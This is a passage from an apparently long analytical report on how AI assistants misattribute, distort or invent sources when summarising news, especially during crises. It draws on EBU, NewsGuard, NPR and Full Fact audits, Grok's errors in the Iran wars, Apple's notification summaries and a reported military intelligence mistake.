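| Editorialization | Whether the assistant added a judgment that readers could attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of the 2,221 answers that referred to its material | 2–15% |

The headline of the press release, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives 45% as the share of the time that assistants misrepresent the news. This overstates the ratings, because an answer with every fact right still counted towards the 45% if it had no link to a specific page, which was treated as a significant sourcing issue.

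Gemini also accounts for much of the sourcing figure. By the EBU's raw counts, it produced 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing issues. Gemini had such issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT, 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity, and 18% for those three combined. It gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers.

More than half of Gemini's answers (54%) credited a broadcaster in words, with phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources", but linked to some other site or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. An evaluator who counted only missing attributions would have missed this fault. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini credited its account to CBC News three times but listed five sources, none of them from CBC. In an answer about bird flu, it referred to an expert consensus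 "from the BBC News and other health authorities", which wrongly presented BBC News as a health authority.

Perplexity invented an attribution in a different way. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not. If an assistant treated a ministry's silence about a missile strike the same way, it would report a denial that the ministry never made.

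Readers can also follow an attribution through several pages without reaching the source. Radio France asked Gemini the same question about Musk, and Gemini credited one claim to a Wikipedia page. That page credited it to "some media outlets", with a footnote to a subscriber-only *Le Monde* article.

### How close "opinion and fact" comes to attribution loss

Each of the four assistants had significant issues separating opinion from fact in 6–8% of its answers. The journalists recorded lesser issues in another 474 answers. By those counts, 24% of all answers were at least somewhat unclear about what was opinion.

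In some of the examples, the assistant omitted the source of a claim. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot replied that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The sentence came from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, whom Copilot did not mention. The Dutch broadcaster NOS complained that assistants presented statements by politicians and climate experts as facts reported by NOS. The category also includes opinions credited to the wrong person. ChatGPT attributed views on Ukraine's minerals deal to President Volodymyr Zelensky, although the linked article clearly attributed them to the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

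A ministry's death toll isn't an opinion, and an assistant could omit its source without failing the other criteria either. If the assistant writes "40 people died" and links to an article, the answer passes on sourcing because the article contains the number. If 40 is the latest figure, the answer also passes on accuracy. A strict journalist might still say it lacks context, but one who thought the toll was well established would have no reason to.

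The 6% is also a share of all answers, including those to questions like "Where is Elon Musk from?", which involve few opinions. The rate must be higher among answers that did contain somebody's opinion, but the EBU did not count those separately. The 6% could therefore be well below the true rate at which answers about a war lose attribution. It could also be too high for simple reports, because it includes opinions credited to the wrong person.

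### Which questions caused the most trouble

The EBU ranked the core questions by how often the answers had significant issues other than sourcing.

| Question | Answers with significant issues, sourcing excluded |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Why did the US bomb Yemen? | 46% |
| How did Trump calculate the tariffs? | 46% |
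| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

Each question drew about 90 answers, so the order of the first four means little, but the gap between them and the last two is much too large to be chance. The EBU attributes the trouble partly to fast-changing stories and partly to questions that require clear attribution of contested claims. The trade war question involves both. The answer to the Myanmar question is a number, so that question is the closest in the audit to the death tolls discussed earlier.

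The earthquake had struck in March, about two months before the broadcasters asked about it, so assistants had trouble with the toll even after the news had slowed. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one account. Copilot similarly told NOS that Francis was the current pope and also that he had died on 21 April 2025.

Few of the core questions concerned stories that were still breaking. The organizers had to coordinate many broadcasters, so they chose the questions earlier than the BBC had for its first study. The EBU acknowledged that assistants are known to struggle with developing news. The audit does not show how the assistants would have done in the first hours after the earthquake, but the results for Myanmar give little reason to expect better.

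### Two answers in detail

Copilot's answer to Radio-Canada stated that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those its trading partners apply, and that the calculation took into account subsidies, taxes on goods and services, and restrictive regulations. The evaluator pointed out that this was only the White House's claim and that several economists had refuted it. Copilot could have avoided the problem by beginning with "The White House says" and adding that economists dispute the explanation.

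The EBU treated this as a failure to separate opinion from fact, although how a government calculated a tariff is a matter of fact. The 6% therefore includes some unattributed factual claims, presumably ones that a journalist recognized as one side's version. A claim that nobody had yet disputed would have been easier to miss, and most claims in the first hours of a crisis have not yet been disputed.

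Other answers to the same question made the opposite mistake. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that Trump had often used "simplistic, even flawed" methods, and cited RTBF, which had used neither word. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ZDF that the formula was "politically motivated", but neither of the ZDF pages it cited said so. Readers could have taken the White House's explanation as settled from Copilot's answer, or a critic's view as settled from Perplexity's, without learning that there were two sides.

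In the second case, soon after the Myanmar earthquake, the US Geological Survey (USGS), the government agency that monitors earthquakes, used a computer model to estimate the likely number of deaths. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE reported the estimate. When RTVE put the question to Gemini, Gemini wrote that the USGS, "cited by RTVE", had initially estimated that the toll could exceed 10,000.

Gemini's attribution was close to ideal. It named the source, distinguished it from the outlet, and included a hedge. But it wrote only "could" where the model, according to RTVE, had given a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. "Could" would fit a probability of 2% or 90% just as well.

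RTVE's suggested wording is better because it restores the 35%, but that isn't the probability of the outcome Gemini described, which was more than 10,000 deaths. The 35% covers only tolls between 10,000 and 100,000, and RTVE's sentence leaves out whatever probability the model assigned to higher tolls. A summary that gives a probability also has to give the exact outcome it applies to.

Perplexity made a different mistake with the same estimate when answering a question from the Italian broadcaster Rai. It gave the range of 10,000 to 100,000 and said these figures had not been officially confirmed. They were a forecast from the immediate aftermath, which no ministry could have confirmed, but Perplexity's wording makes them sound like a count of deaths awaiting official confirmation. An assistant that adds "unconfirmed" to every early number will sometimes mislead readers about what kind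 of number it is.

### Objections to the audit

The EBU study's instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting probably caused some of the errors the study recorded. The EBU suspects that Gemini wrote "according to Radio France" because the prompt had asked for Radio France, without finding the broadcaster's articles. Most people don't begin a question that way, so Gemini's 54% may be a poor guide to ordinary use. The EBU replies that the instruction did not stop assistants from using other outlets, and that raters did not mark answers down for doing so. This reply doesn't address whether the instruction led assistants to credit a broadcaster whose articles they hadn't used.

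The raters also had an interest in the result. They worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants used, and the EBU cited the findings to argue for regulation and for more control over that material. CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism among products, but not a general bias against all of them. But a journalist at the outlet is well placed to notice that an assistant has changed a quote or attributed an expert's view to the outlet. Outside raters would probably have missed some of these errors.

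It is hard to judge how much the ratings depended on the rater, because the published method doesn't include how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. The EBU gave all the journalists the same definitions, examples and video briefing. Even so, one broadcaster found significant problems with opinion and fact in 1% of answers and another in 17%. Each rated only about 120 core answers, so these percentages represent roughly one answer and 20 answers. The EBU warns that differences in how strictly the journalists rated may explain part of the variation, along with differences in language and in the articles available online.

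The audit also has no human baseline, because the journalists who rated the assistants' answers didn't rate news articles or answers written by people against the same criteria. The 45% therefore can't show whether assistants are worse than the alternatives. News outlets lose attribution too, as CBS did when its tweet about Przewodów stated as fact that two Russian missiles had entered Poland. Comparisons within the audit are therefore more informative than its totals. The most useful comparison is between contested or changing stories and simple, settled facts, because the same raters applied the same standards to both.

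### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC had published a smaller study of the same four assistants in February 2025, using answers from December 2024. To compare the two rounds, the EBU used only answers that the BBC had rated.

| Answers with significant issues, BBC only | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
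| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

The fall from 12% to 3% is the most relevant here. It amounts to about 43 answers in the first round and seven in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, though it could explain the fall in accuracy problems. Sourcing problems declined for every assistant except Gemini, whose rate stayed at about 47%.

Differences between the two rounds could have pushed the results in either direction. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made the second round harder. But the first round's questions were closer to events and probably included more developing stories, which should have made the second round easier. Even if the improvement is real, the BBC's 3% may not apply to news in other languages, because it was at the low end for the participating broadcasters.

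### Chatbots and known falsehoods

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news websites, has been testing chatbots on false claims since 2024. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), it takes these from a catalogue of provably false claims. Its analysts ask the chatbots about them and record whether each chatbot repeats the claim, refutes it or declines to respond.

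The audit closest to crisis news covers June 2025, when Israel and Iran were at war. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, collected 330 answers from 11 chatbots. The chatbots repeated a false claim in 94 answers (28%), refuted it in 198 (60%) and gave no real response in 38 (12%). Besides the war, the claims covered the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, a US budget bill and elections in Moldova.

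The chatbots did worst on a story that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The claim began with posts about a screenshot from Flightradar24, a website that tracks aircraft. Britain's *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au then repeated it. Flightradar24 told NewsGuard that no planes from the airline Cargolux had entered Iranian airspace, and Cargolux denied the story. Six days after the claim appeared, six of the 11 chatbots stated it as fact. Perplexity's automated account on X wrote that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing, but those reports did not independently confirm it if they all relied on the same misread flight data.

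A chatbot could instead have written that *The Telegraph* had reported the flight based on tracking data and that nobody had confirmed it. That answer would have been accurate and useful, but it would have neither repeated the claim as fact nor refuted it, so it wouldn't have fit neatly into NewsGuard's three categories. NewsGuard measures whether chatbots reject falsehoods, which they can do without naming any source.

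Every claim in the test is also false, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. On 28 February 2026, it would have wrongly denied that Khamenei was dead. NewsGuard can choose its claims only after someone has disproved them, whereas readers in the first hours of a crisis face claims that could prove true or false. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject because it supplies data that AI developers use to train and restrict their models.

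The two audits ranked Gemini and Perplexity in opposite order. NewsGuard found that Gemini repeated false claims in 16.67% of its answers in August 2025, the second-best result after Claude's 10%, The Decoder reported. Perplexity repeated them almost half the time. In the EBU's audit two months earlier, Gemini had the most answers with significant issues and Perplexity the fewest. The models may have changed over the summer, but the rankings more likely differ because rejecting a known falsehood and crediting a true claim to the right source are different skills.

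### Fewer refusals

Chatbots used to avoid some of these errors by declining to answer. In August 2024 they gave no response to 31% of NewsGuard's prompts. A year later they answered every prompt, and the share of responses containing false claims had risen from 18% to 35%, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The company blames web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but exposed them to propaganda sites that they treated as credible.

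| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no response | Refuted the claim | Repeated it, as a share of actual responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

About 26% of the responses chatbots gave in 2024 were false, so the rate among responses rose by about a third rather than doubling. The share of prompts on which they refuted the claim also rose. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release that its broader failure rate, which counts non-responses as failures, had fallen from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how harmful a non-response is compared with a false answer, and someone deciding whether to flee a city might well prefer no answer to a false one.

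The EBU also found that assistants rarely refuse to answer. They refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Assistants can lose the source of a claim only when they answer, so fewer refusals gave them more opportunities to do so. An assistant can still answer cautiously by stating the limits of what is known, as in "The ministry says 40 people died, and nobody else has confirmed it." A BBC evaluator criticized a Gemini answer for filling a gap with explanation where a good journalist would have stated those limits.

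### Tests from 2026

The EBU and BBC figures come from models that are now well out of date. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the audit came out. The EBU said at the time that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still using the October 2025 results to call for rules on AI, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

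NewsGuard has since moved from monthly to quarterly audits. In January 2026 it tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on ten false claims, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026), about the same as in June 2025. But NewsGuard uses new claims each time, so a similar score could mean that the models did not change or that the claims became harder to detect.

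The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a benchmark that comes closer to measuring attribution. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. One of the five criteria, transparency, covers whether a chatbot expresses uncertainty, credits good sources and separates fact from opinion. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the sensitive political questions, but the models were inconsistent in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. The questions covered subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, where answers can be checked against official rules, unlike claims made in the first hours of an attack.

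NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more recent test by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard. They chose 15 false stories about current events that had been spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each story, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots in July 2026. The leading questions were worded as if the story were true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a historic site that Russia had shelled.

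An answer passed only if it began correctly, accurately examined the premise or the sources somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots passed about three-quarters of the time. NPR also checked ordinary search results for the same questions, a comparison missing from the EBU's audit. A search failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots left the false stories unchallenged less often than search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google's summaries refuted most of the stories, while Bing's usually did not.

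Two of the answers treated sources differently. Asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and linked accounts and had not been publicly audited. This told readers who was making the claim and why they should be careful. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated *Le Point*. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end.

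NPR counted answers like Meta AI's as failures. Google objected to NPR's method, and a spokesperson said that many of the failed responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were too rare to represent normal use. DuckDuckGo, whose AI summaries NPR also tested, made a similar complaint. Anthropic said that Claude is designed to point out when claims are disputed or when sources have a particular viewpoint. OpenAI referred to its published rules for ChatGPT, under which it should rely on evidence and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. Those rules are of limited use for an hour-old death toll, because there is no scientific position on it yet.

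Microsoft said its answers were based on search results and that it encouraged users to check the sources. The failed Bing searches that NPR had shared with the company no longer produce an AI summary, and Google said it had also updated some of its answers. These fixes would improve both companies' scores if NPR repeated the same questions, but they don't show how the systems would handle a new false story.

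## What have AI systems done during actual crises?

Much of the evidence about what AI systems tell people during a crisis comes from two wars involving Iran, one in June 2025 and one that began on 28 February 2026. Most of it concerns Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Users mainly asked Grok whether videos and images were real, so the best-documented errors are misread images and invented details. In both years, chatbots also dismissed genuine pictures. The clearest loss of attribution happened inside the US military, where a chatbot's conclusion about a ship's cargo went into an intelligence report.

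### Three hundred answers about one video

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok under a post and ask about it for free. The Israel-Iran war that June was an early test of how people would use this. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study by researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, started with about 450,000 posts that Grok had published in English, Arabic and Spanish between 12 and 15 June. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pick out those about the conflict, which left nearly 130,000. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification.

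The researchers sorted the 130,000 posts by topic but did not score them for accuracy. Their error rate comes from a single AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. The video, which the uploader presented as Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv, reached 6.8 million views. The uploader insisted it was real and challenged people to check with Grok, which replied that it was "likely fabricated." Users kept asking. They tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 answers.

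Before X displayed a community note, a correction written by users, 31% of Grok's answers wrongly accepted that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Including answers that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport raises the figure to 34%. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. The 312 answers all respond to the same question, so the rate could be quite different for another video.

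In some wrong answers, Grok placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. It also claimed that the picture contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only writing in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. In other answers, Grok attributed the damage to a real missile attack that the video didn't show, which the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had carried out on Ben Gurion on 4 May.

The same confusion affected a second AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok repeatedly said that the video appeared to be real, citing current reporting by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had reported real Iranian missile strikes on Tel Aviv, but their reporting didn't support the claim that the video showed them. A reader who checked the citations would have found accurate articles from well-known newsrooms and could easily have become more convinced that the video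 was real.

The community note on the airport video was visible by 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok used the note as evidence against the video 67 times, although it still called the footage real in a few answers. Grok became more accurate once other people had checked the video, but in the first hours of an attack, often nobody has done that yet. Even without a fact-check, Grok could have told users who had posted the video and that it had found no independent confirmation of it.

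### Mistakes about who is speaking

Some of Grok's errors in June 2025 concerned the identity of a source. Users asked whether an account called Daily Iran Military, which X labelled as a commentary account, belonged to the Iranian armed forces. Grok described it as "the official account of Iran's military" in one reply and "not the official Iranian military account" in another. It also described an Arabic-language account with an official-sounding name as both "not an official Iranian government account" and "tied to Iran's government." DFRLab counts these two descriptions as inconsistent too, though an account can have ties to a government without being official. Both accounts had the blue checkmark that once marked verified accounts and now comes with a paid subscription.

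A mistake of this kind would spoil any summary based on it. For example, "Iran's military said its missiles had destroyed the airport" is a false attribution if a commentator made the claim. An assistant can correctly attribute claims to the army only if it knows which accounts belong to the army.

Grok did much better with a rumour about an Iranian general, Esmail Qaani. On 13 June an X user wrote that Qaani was an Israeli asset and was safe in Israel. The same user had posted this before as an April Fool's joke, but the new post got more than four million views. In the more than 170 answers the researchers read, Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim. It may have done worse with the airport video because news sites were full of reports of real strikes, which seemed to support a fake video of one, while there was no similar coverage to support the rumour about Qaani. This is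 a guess, since there are only one rumour and two videos to compare. Ideally, Grok would also have mentioned the April Fool's post, because readers would learn more about the source from that than from the word "unverified".

### Grok in the 2026 war

Users turned to Grok again in the 2026 war. The Iranian fact-checking project Factnameh reviewed some of Grok's answers in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, published by ASL19 and on Factnameh's site.

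| What users showed Grok | What it really was | What Grok answered |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a bombed school | The strike on Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February | A school attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, in 2014 |
| Photographs of rows of new graves | Graves for the victims in Minab | Jakarta, Indonesia; elsewhere, a different explanation |
| Silent video of missiles falling like rain | AI-generated | In English, Iranian strikes on Israel, with a date; in Arabic, something connected with Gaza |
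| Picture of a missile bearing the words "In memory of Epstein Island victims" | AI-generated, with the words added later | The writing says "Death to Israel" |
| Video of destruction, shared as Iranian strikes on Israel | An earlier Israeli strike on Gaza | Recent footage from Tehran |
| Video of people pledging loyalty to a cardboard figure of Mojtaba Khamenei, the supreme leader's son | AI-generated | Sometimes fabricated, sometimes real |

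The reviewers chose these examples because Grok got them wrong, and they didn't count its correct answers, so their review can't establish an error rate or whether Grok had improved since June 2025. It does show that the same faults persisted into another war. Grok's errors didn't consistently favour either side. It accepted a fake video of Iranian missiles hitting Israel, which made Iran look stronger, but it also said that a school bombing in Iran had happened elsewhere. It rejected the false claim that the Gaza footage showed damage in Israel, but replaced it with another false claim.

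Grok gave no correct answer about the missile video in either language. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media literacy project MediaWise, told the reviewers that Grok's guess about what an image shows depends partly on the wording of the question. A question in Arabic could therefore lead it to name a different war. Mahadevan advised narrower requests, such as "Describe only what you can see" or asking what would need to be confirmed elsewhere. Asking "Is this real?" pushes the model to go beyond the image. However, the review didn't compare the two kinds of question on the same images.

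According to ASL19, people often took Grok's wrong answers as confirmation and passed them on. They were treating Grok as an independent source, though its answers were based only on the picture, the question and whatever posts or articles it found. If Grok labels a video real because other X users say it is, and those users then quote Grok, they have no more evidence than they started with, as with the tariff rumour of April 2025.

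### True reports dismissed

Grok's answer about Peshawar did more damage than a missing attribution would have. Iranian outlets were correctly reporting that a school in Minab had been hit, but anyone who believed Grok had good reason to think Iranians were passing off old pictures from Pakistan as proof of a new atrocity. A more careful assistant could have written, "Iranian outlets say this video shows the school in Minab; the location has not been confirmed."

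Training may be part of the explanation. If a model doesn't search for news, or finds little when it does, it may fall back on an older attack that its training covered. It can also tell a user that an event didn't happen when the event is too recent to be in its training. Grok can draw on current posts, however, so its training alone doesn't explain the mistake about Minab.

In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, ChatGPT told some users that a genuine photograph was fake. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had posted the picture, which showed National Guard troops sleeping on a floor, and accused President Trump of sending them without food, water or a place to sleep. The users doubted the picture and gave it to ChatGPT, then accused Newsom of sharing a fake image after it gave its answer. A team led by Hany Farid, a media forensics specialist at the University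 of California, Berkeley, established that the photograph was authentic, as Farid recounted in Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025), an NPR story.

For the same story, NPR gave three systems other than Grok photos and videos that supposedly showed the Israel-Iran war. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly responded that one image wasn't from this war, but wrongly attributed it to other military operations. Claude responded that it could not authenticate the material. Claude's answer was the safest of the three but also the least useful, since the other two correctly ruled out the current war. Either of them would have given the best answer if it had responded only that the image was not from the current conflict.

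A more suspicious chatbot would have done better with the airport video but worse with the Newsom photograph. Attributing the claim to its source partly avoids this trade-off. "Newsom posted this picture and says it shows troops in Los Angeles" is true whether or not the picture is genuine, so the chatbot doesn't have to judge the image. But that statement doesn't answer a user who asks "Is this real?", and that user may just try another chatbot.

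### After a fact check appears

Grok's answers about the airport video improved when a correction became available, but that doesn't always happen. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and royal family quarrels. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its own fact checks.

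The difference may be due to where the correction appears. X attaches a community note to the post that a user is asking Grok about. To use a fact check, an assistant has to find it through a search, recognize that it concerns the same claim, and choose it over pages that repeat the falsehood. Those pages can stay online for years, as Ukrainska Pravda's headline about Russian missiles in Poland has. An assistant may therefore still misreport a claim after it has been resolved.

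### Three assistants on Khamenei's death

On 2 March 2026, a day after Iranian state media announced Ali Khamenei's death, the journalist Amanda Caswell compared three AI assistants for *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* (Tom's Guide, 2026). The first of her seven prompts asked for a summary of the previous 48 hours, the sources confirming Khamenei's death, and Iranian state media's response.

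Caswell found that ChatGPT sorted the confirmations into categories but added details about successor councils and public reactions that weren't in the verified search results. ChatGPT therefore invented details even in an answer that dealt with sources. Gemini put the strike at "approximately 9:40 local time", which Caswell marked as an error because Reuters had reported 9:45. This was hardly an error, since "approximately" covers a difference of five minutes. Caswell preferred Claude's answer, which kept to information from established news outlets. The prompt asked which sources were confirming the death, so we can't tell from this test whether the assistants would have named them without being asked.

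Another prompt, closer to the problem of a disputed death toll, asked the assistants to contrast an American claim of 32,000 civilian casualties in Iran's January protests with the Iranian Red Crescent's figures. Claude showed where each estimate came from and explained what the Red Crescent had actually said. ChatGPT identified the main sources and said the figures were contested, but Caswell thought it oversimplified the Red Crescent's role.

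Claude won all seven rounds, but one person wrote the prompts and judged the answers, and some of the judgments are questionable. Caswell faulted Gemini for dating President Assad's fall in Syria to June 2025 instead of December 2024, but the prompt itself had the year wrong, referring to "the 2025 fall of President Assad." Caswell also criticized ChatGPT for hedging where its sources were ambiguous, and for giving ranges instead of precise figures for Iran's exchange rate and the oil price. In the first days of a war, a range may well be the more honest answer. The test illustrates how a reviewer can reward attribution in one answer and penalize appropriate uncertainty in another.

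### Invented headlines under the BBC's name

Apple's AI notification summaries reached people who, unlike chatbot users, had not knowingly put a question to a machine. The feature condensed a stack of iPhone alerts into a line or two, which appeared under the name and icon of the app that had sent them. In December 2024, one summary of BBC News alerts stated that Luigi Mangione, who was charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Mangione was alive and in custody, and the BBC had not reported that he shot himself.

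A month earlier, a summary of *New York Times* alerts had read "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but nobody had arrested him. The original alert is still recognizable in the summary, but shortening it turned a court's decision into an event that hadn't happened, which is a severe form of certainty inflation. The line about Mangione was closer to invention. In both cases, the display falsely attributed the claim to a news organization.

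After the BBC complained, Apple promised in January 2025 to make it clearer when a notification was an AI summary, then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Better labels would have shown readers that Apple's software, not the BBC, had chosen the words, but not which words were wrong. Suspending the feature solved that problem for news alerts, but also removed the convenience the summaries were meant to provide.

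### A chatbot's conclusion in an intelligence report

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the interception. CNN revealed the episode that September in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it.

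The shipping journalist Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarized how the claim got into the report. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and produced the conclusion that the cargo was nuclear. With the help of AI, the analyst then wrote this up in the usual format for intelligence reports.

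In the first step, the chatbot either invented a fact or misread one. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning the model made it up. But CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell how much the chatbot's answer differed from the manifest. If the manifest listed a pump or valve with both nuclear and ordinary uses, for example, the chatbot could have reached the same conclusion without inventing any cargo.

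The source seems to have disappeared at the second step. The claim came directly from a chatbot, which had inferred it from documents and intercepts. A passage of CNN's article quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) strongly suggests that the finished report didn't say so. Officials looked deeper "only just before the planned operation" and discovered that the analyst had generated the report with the help of AI, which they evidently hadn't known when they sent up the aircraft. The report may still have mentioned AI somewhere and its readers overlooked it. The Maritime Executive describes the report as "formatted like any other", and Schuler observes that the familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

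Listing the chatbot's sources would have made its conclusion look better supported than it was, because it really had used a manifest and classified intelligence. One sentence could have separated the evidence from the judgment, as ODNI requires: "A chatbot inferred from the manifest and intercepted signals that the cargo is nuclear, and no analyst has checked this." Commanders who read that would probably have asked for a check before sending anyone to board the ship.

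The case also shows that a person who passes on an AI system's output may not catch its mistakes. The analyst had access to the material, chose the question and sent the result up the chain of command, but didn't notice the mistake. Officials caught it by going back to the underlying intelligence. Someone at home reading a chatbot's summary of a missile strike usually can't do the equivalent, which would be to call the ministry or visit the morgue.

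All these accounts of the ship depend on CNN's four unnamed sources. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Slashdot's headline presented that person's assessment as fact. The Straits Times' short description of its story says that an analyst had misidentified the cargo, but the story itself, like CNN's sources, blames the chatbot.

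CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before. They said military organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Nobody has published a count of those errors, so the ship incident could be a rare accident or one of many mistakes that officials usually catch earlier.

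## Why does a summary drop the source?

An attribution can be lost at any of several steps between a news agency's story and an AI summary. In the invented sentence used earlier, "At least 40 people were killed, the health ministry said; the army said it was investigating," the words "the health ministry said" could disappear. Researchers have tested only some of these steps, and almost none of their tests used crisis news.

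| Step | How the ministry could disappear | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting passages | The software picks a later paragraph that gives the toll without repeating who announced it. | No direct test |
| Merging articles | The model blends the ministry's noon figure with a hospital's evening figure. | No direct test |
| Writing the answer | The model has "the health ministry said" in its input and leaves it out. | Observed with news and legal documents |
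| Shortening | The summary has room for the toll but not for its source. | Controlled tests on notes for AI agents |
| Rewriting again | Each version starts from the last one instead of the agency's story. | Tests on scientific and medical sentences, which measured certainty |

### Cut passages and merged articles

The usual style of news writing makes it easy to lose a source when software selects passages. AP lets its writers stop repeating an attribution once the context makes the source completely clear. An agency story can therefore name a ministry as its source in the first paragraph and write in the sixth, "Twelve of the 40 dead were children." If someone asks about children and the software retrieves only the sixth paragraph, the model receives the claim without its source. Even if it copies the sentence accurately, it can mislead the reader. Checking the answer against the retrieved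 passage would not reveal the mistake, because the source is named elsewhere in the story.

Merging articles could cause a different error. Suppose that at noon the ministry reports at least 40 dead, and that evening a hospital director says staff have counted 15 bodies. A model given both reports might write "between 15 and 40 people died", a range that neither source gave. The EBU's auditors saw assistants combine articles from different dates, but they did not trace what happened to the attributions in them.

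Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested either one directly. They can't account for every lost attribution, because models also drop attributions when they have the complete documents.

### Losing a source that is in the input

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three AI tools on a task a reporter might give them. They collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, half of them news articles and most of the rest legal documents. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads and cites them. One of the researchers checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence.

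Twelve answers contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support, a rate of 13% for NotebookLM and 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini. The tools added unsupported descriptions of the documents, such as who the intended readers were, and stated other people's opinions as fact. For example, a senator's opinion at a hearing became an undisputed statement about the dangers of TikTok, and concerns quoted in a news article became the tool's own assertions. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" but didn't say who saw it that way. The tools rarely invented names or numbers.

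Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift", and it is the closest thing to a direct observation of attribution loss in news-based answers. The drift occurred both when ChatGPT and NotebookLM retrieved passages and when the researchers put the full text of the documents into Gemini's prompt. A badly cut passage can't explain a loss when the model has the entire text, so some attributions must disappear while the model is writing.

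The study is too small to show how often this happens. It covers one topic, one person judged the answers, and the paper doesn't count attribution drift separately from other faults. Its examples are also opinions and concerns rather than factual claims such as a death toll.

### Too little room for the source

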